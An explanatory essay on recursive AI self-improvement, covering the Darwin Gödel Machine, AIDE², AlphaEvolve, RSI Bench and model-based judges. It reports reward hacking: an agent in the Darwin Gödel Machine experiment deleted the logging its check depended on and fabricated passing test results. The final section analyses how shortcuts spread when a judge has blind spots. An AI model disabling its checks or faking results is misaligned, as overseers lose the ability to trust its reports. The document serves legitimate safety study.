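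Zhang and colleagues also assume that an agent with a higher coding score is better at modifying itself. That is reasonable, since both are programming tasks, but an agent can score higher without being better at modifying itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that instead judges an agent by the success of its descendants, a measure called metaproductivity. The Darwin Gödel Machine also could not change its own archive or its rule for choosing parents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a later system called Hyperagents lets the agent edit the procedure that modifies it.

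### An agent that removed the evidence

In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to use the same loop to stop the language model from faking software tests. When its input got very long, the model sometimes wrote what looked like passing results from a test it hadn't run. The researchers had the software record a special marker whenever the agent used a tool, so a marker in the model's own prose showed that it was imitating a tool. The system scored agents from 0 to 2, with higher scores for less faking.

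Over 150 rounds, one line of agents reached a score of 1.67 through legitimate changes, such as deleting claims about tools that had not run. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the code that recorded the markers the check looked for, despite an instruction to leave the markers alone. The model could still invent test results, but the check could no longer detect them.

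The researchers hid the checking functions from the agents while the agents modified themselves. This kind of cheating was more frequent when the functions were left visible, so hiding them evidently helps, but it didn't stop an agent from disabling the records that the check relied on.

### AIDE² and the ignition test

The company Weco AI has tested recursive improvement more directly. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system in which one research agent rewrites another.

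The inner agent receives a program and a score to improve, and keeps editing the program until it has spent a fixed amount of money. Its tasks include training models, solving optimisation puzzles, and improving the software around other agents. During the search it sees a public score for each attempt. The system then grades the agent on private data that the agent never sees:

*g*(*a*) = (1/*T*) Σ *r*ₜ

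Here *a* is the agent, *T* is the number of tasks, and *r*ₜ is the private score of the agent's submitted solution to task *t*. An outer agent reads the grades, rewrites the inner agent's code, and keeps the new version only if its grade is higher than the best so far. Since every version gets the same budget, a higher grade means the agent achieves more per dollar.

In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, seven of which raised the best score, taking it from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own research agent, which took two years of human work, scored 0.749. The final version also matched or beat that agent on four outside benchmarks, but an earlier version did better than the final one on two of them. One of the four involved improving the forecasts of a physics-based weather model, a kind of task the selection tests did not include.

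Several of the changes would make sense to any programmer. The original agent always worked on its best solution so far, while the final one alternated among five strategies. The final agent also read a short summary at each step instead of rereading its entire history, which made its prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks and left more money for experiments. Another added rule was meant to avoid choosing solutions that had scored well by luck, but when the researchers replayed it on finished runs, it had never changed a choice.

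Despite the paper's title, the main run doesn't meet the strict definition of recursive self-improvement, because Weco's human-built outer agent produced all the improved agents and none of them took over its job. Five of the seven successful rewrites came in the first half of the run and two in the second, which looks more like slowing down than speeding up.

The researchers therefore ran what they call an ignition test. They put the best agent from the first 50 steps in charge of the outer loop for three new runs, and the human-built agent in charge for three others. The average grade after 50 steps was 0.780 for the discovered agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The discovered agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built one, but individual runs varied so much that Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. More runs would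 have been too expensive.

The main run had ended at almost the same grade, 0.778. About 0.78 may be the highest grade that better software can get from this language model on these tasks, but the runs are too short to tell. If it is, even a much better outer agent would have found little left to improve.

### AlphaEvolve speeds up its own model's training

The systems above improve the software around a frozen model. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on Google's Gemini models, has had a small effect on the training of Gemini. Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and a database of earlier programs supplies examples for the next round (Google DeepMind, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025).

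One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a kernel for multiplying large matrices, a short routine that runs constantly during training. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide the work into pieces, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only that much. Halving the training time would take about 69 successive savings of 1% each.

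Some other software has more room for improvement. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the payments company Klarna used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest models. It also reports that AlphaEvolve is now regularly used in designing Google's next AI chips. The system took two days to achieve what had previously taken people months on one problem, deciding what a computer should keep in its fast memory.

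These results don't show that AlphaEvolve became better at making improvements. Training Gemini in 1% less time doesn't make it a better programmer. AlphaEvolve would benefit only if Google used the savings to build a stronger Gemini, and only once that model was ready. In 2025, AlphaEvolve's developers described the gains as moderate, with months between versions. The feedback loop exists, but the published gain per cycle is so far tiny compared with the gains from human work and larger budgets over the same period.

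*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a September 2026 survey of the whole field, similarly concludes that some systems have improved how they produce later updates in limited settings, but that no study has established reliably accelerating improvement.

### How much of the research can AI do?

In *Introducing RSI Bench*, Yi and Gosai (2026) measured how well AI agents do the kind of work such a loop would need. The benchmark, from the company Scale, has 45 tasks written by about 60 researchers, in areas such as choosing training data, designing models and building evaluators. An agent gets a working baseline and up to 12 hours on a high-end chip to improve it. It is then scored on a hidden test by how much of the gap between the baseline and a perfect result it closes. For example, an agent that improves on a baseline of 11% of problems solved to reach 74% has closed 63 of the 89 missing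 points, or 71%.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of 13 models, closed 29.7% of the gap on average, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%. On pretraining tasks, no model averaged more than 6.2%. The agents often stopped early, tested the wrong ideas or looked for shortcuts. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived.

That seems right, but the numbers compare agents with perfection, not with human researchers, who might also close only a small part of the gap in 12 hours. Perfection is also sometimes impossible. Suppose a baseline model has a loss of 1.5, and 0.5 of that is unavoidable because text is never fully predictable. If the benchmark counts zero loss as perfect, an agent that closes 6.2% of the gap has removed about 9% of the avoidable loss. The scores are also rising quickly. GPT-6 Astra, released about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 24.9%.

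OpenAI has measured how well agents do its own researchers' work. It estimated that in October 2026 agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). It put the figure for March at 23% (OpenAI, 2026, *Research acceleration*). Success varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing the complex code that runs finished models.

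These rates depend on which tasks researchers hand over. They overstate what agents can do if researchers delegate only tasks they expect an agent to manage, and understate progress if researchers hand over harder tasks as the agents improve. People still chose most of the research directions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI sorted its agents' work from January to August by phase of research, and that high-level planning remained rare.

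Anthropic has reported similar figures. In September it said that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, where "leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News that people have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. On that view, models have been helping to build their successors for some time, and people are doing a shrinking share of the work.

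### What explains the fall in pretraining loss?

The evaluation group METR found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did before, which might be a sign that AI is already speeding up AI research. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, so the faster fall is probably due to better methods or data rather than more computing power alone.

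We can't tell from the record what that was or who found it. It could be better data, including text that other models had rewritten. In Patel and Han's experiments with small models, data had contributed more than model design. It could also be a new idea from a human researcher. AI agents may have helped, but in March, when the faster decline had already begun, they completed less than a quarter of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks. They probably didn't start the decline, then, although researchers were also using AI in less independent ways. When OpenAI published the losses, it wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which suggests the company didn't think this had already happened.

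The poor results on RSI Bench's pretraining tasks are only weak evidence for the same conclusion, because those tests used public models and a few hours on one chip. OpenAI has stronger models and far more hardware.

### Will AI research go the way of mathematics?

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. A major reason for the change is how fast AI advanced in mathematics, where models went on to prove results that people had failed to prove for more than a century.

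How far the comparison holds depends mostly on evaluation. Unlike a proof checker, an experiment in AI research produces noisy results, takes hours or weeks, and uses chips that other experiments need. In AIDE², a single lucky grade could have made a worse agent the new record holder, and the extra runs that might have made the ignition test conclusive were too expensive.

AI research is closer to mathematics than most sciences are, because some of its results are easy to check. A faster kernel is easy to recognise, and AlphaEvolve found one by testing candidates on real hardware. A lower loss on unseen text is also hard to fake. AI systems seem likely to improve at this kind of work as they have in mathematics, though probably more slowly.

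Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, doubts that such measures are enough. *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) argues that an explosion requires a closed loop, in which each generation brings bigger gains than the last and no friction builds up. Lambert expects AI to become central to AI development, but also expects friction to break all of these assumptions, making progress look more linear than exponential.

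One factor that slows AI-driven research is that agents are good at improving a single number, but a lower loss doesn't guarantee a model that people find more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together without making anything else worse. Lambert says more than 90% of the difficulty of the later stages of training is in the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially if the model must not get worse at other things. Progress is also slowed by what Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen called the complexity brake, the idea that the more scientists understand about a field, the harder further progress becomes.

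Lambert wrote this in March 2026 and thought it unclear which tasks beyond coding and operating a computer models would master that year. Mathematics turned out to be one, which is some evidence against Lambert's general pessimism. It is weaker evidence against the specific argument, because a single exact check is enough in mathematics. The results from the loops mostly fit Lambert's picture. AIDE²'s successes became less frequent, and AlphaEvolve's 1% gain came from a part of training that could never have yielded more than about 5%.

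### Data, experiments and computing power

Even if self-generated text has the limits that the collapse experiments and the self-play results suggest, a rapid rise in AI capability could continue, because a system that does AI research isn't confined to its own text. It can find training methods that get more out of existing data. Given enough chips, a computer can test for itself which of two methods trains a model faster.

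The limits would instead affect which abilities improve quickly. No training method can extract a fact about a disease from data that don't contain it. An AI system might become superhuman at programming, mathematics and AI research and still have to wait for laboratories to learn how a drug behaves in patients. It would presumably design better trials and waste fewer of them, but patients would take just as long to respond to the drug.

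Patel's forecast that AI will match the best AI researchers depends mainly on evaluation and computing power. The forecast that it will match the best experts in every field by 2030 also depends on data about those fields, some of which nobody has collected or written down, so someone could accept the first forecast and reject the second.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is less than outsiders tended to assume. If algorithms matter this much, AI systems that discover better ones could improve a great deal without ever larger training runs. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. One obvious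 reason is that people find better algorithms by running experiments, which require computing power.

How much AI can speed up research depends on whether better researchers need fewer experiments. Suppose a typical project is half thinking and programming, and half waiting for results. If AI makes only the thinking and programming ten times faster, the project takes 55% as long. Even if they took no time at all, the project would still take half as long as before. But if the AI also chooses experiments so well that it needs only a tenth as many, the project takes 10% as long.

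AIDE² provides a little evidence that agents can learn to use a budget more efficiently, since its later versions achieved more with the same budget. In RSI Bench, agents often tested the wrong ideas, which suggests that they have a lot to learn. A direct test would give successive models the same number of chips and measure whether each finds improvements faster than the last. The ignition test was a small version of this.

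In a debate that Patel published in late November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil predicted a much longer wait than Patel did, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. He still gave a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. The disagreement is largely about timing and which bottleneck comes first, and hardly anyone involved argues that a shortage of human text alone will stop the loop.

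### When the judge is a model

Many things that matter about an AI system can't be measured the way running times and losses can, including whether it followed the rules, pursued the goal that people intended, or reported its results honestly. People can judge these things, but they can't read everything that thousands of agents do, so another model often judges instead. RSI Bench already works partly this way, as a model checks the record of every trial attempt for rule-breaking before the score counts.

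A judge that makes mistakes at random does limited harm, but a consistent blind spot is much worse. Suppose an agent's honest attempts pass the judge 40% of the time. The agent also knows some shortcuts that break the rules and would pass 90% of the time if the judge didn't recognise them. Training makes the next version's attempts resemble the ones that passed:

- If the judge catches nine out of ten uses of a shortcut, the shortcut passes only 9% of the time. It loses ground to honest work in every round and soon disappears.
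- If the judge never catches a shortcut, its frequency relative to honest work rises 2.25-fold each round. A shortcut that starts in one attempt in a thousand makes up about 5% of attempts after five rounds and 77% after ten.

A judge that catches almost all misconduct at the start can still train a model that misbehaves most of the time, and the overall score would rise throughout. The theory of synthetic data describes the same convergence to an imperfect verifier, but here the model learns a mistaken standard of conduct. Measured tasks make the problem harder to notice, because an exact test of the agent's code can keep showing real improvement while the judge misjudges its behaviour.

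The example is simplified, since honest attempts would also improve and shrink the shortcut's advantage. But judges in self-play have already made consistent mistakes. SCOPE's judge favoured long answers, and the guide in Self-Guided Self-Play let flawed problems through until the researchers rewrote its instructions.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's cheating is the most telling case because it happened when Zhang and colleagues were using the loop to improve the system's behaviour. They suggest that self-improving systems could one day build in better safeguards if the evaluation rewarded them. When they tested this idea, the agent with the perfect score had disabled the check. They caught it because they could read the modified code and the archive kept every change. They also warn that repeated self-modification may produce code too complicated for people to follow. Srikanth and colleagues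 already find it hard to tell which parts of their final agent matter.

A copy of the agent may be an especially poor judge. If a model doesn't recognise that an action is dishonest, a judge built from the same model may not either. Playing against a copy of itself was similarly a poor way to expose KataGo's weakness with ring-shaped groups. A different judge can find such gaps, as can people who deliberately try to break the system. Before the developers of RSI Bench accept a task, they have agents try to cheat its grader, then fix any flaws the agents exploit.

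Self-improvement doesn't always make behavior worse. Srikanth and colleagues had their agents speed up small routines for AI chips, then checked how often a routine that looked fast in isolation brought no benefit in an actual training run. This happened in 55% of cases with the original agent and 32% with the final one, although nobody had selected for this improvement. The sample was only 38 cases, so the difference is about nine cases. The result is still encouraging, and the most likely reason for it is that the system graded agents on private data, where a solution that only looks good gets no credit.

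In another change, the final agent patched a faulty scoring script that crashed whenever a single test case failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. The repair may well have been harmless, but it shows that the agent's code could alter how the agent was scored, and a different agent could have used the same access to exploit the evaluation.
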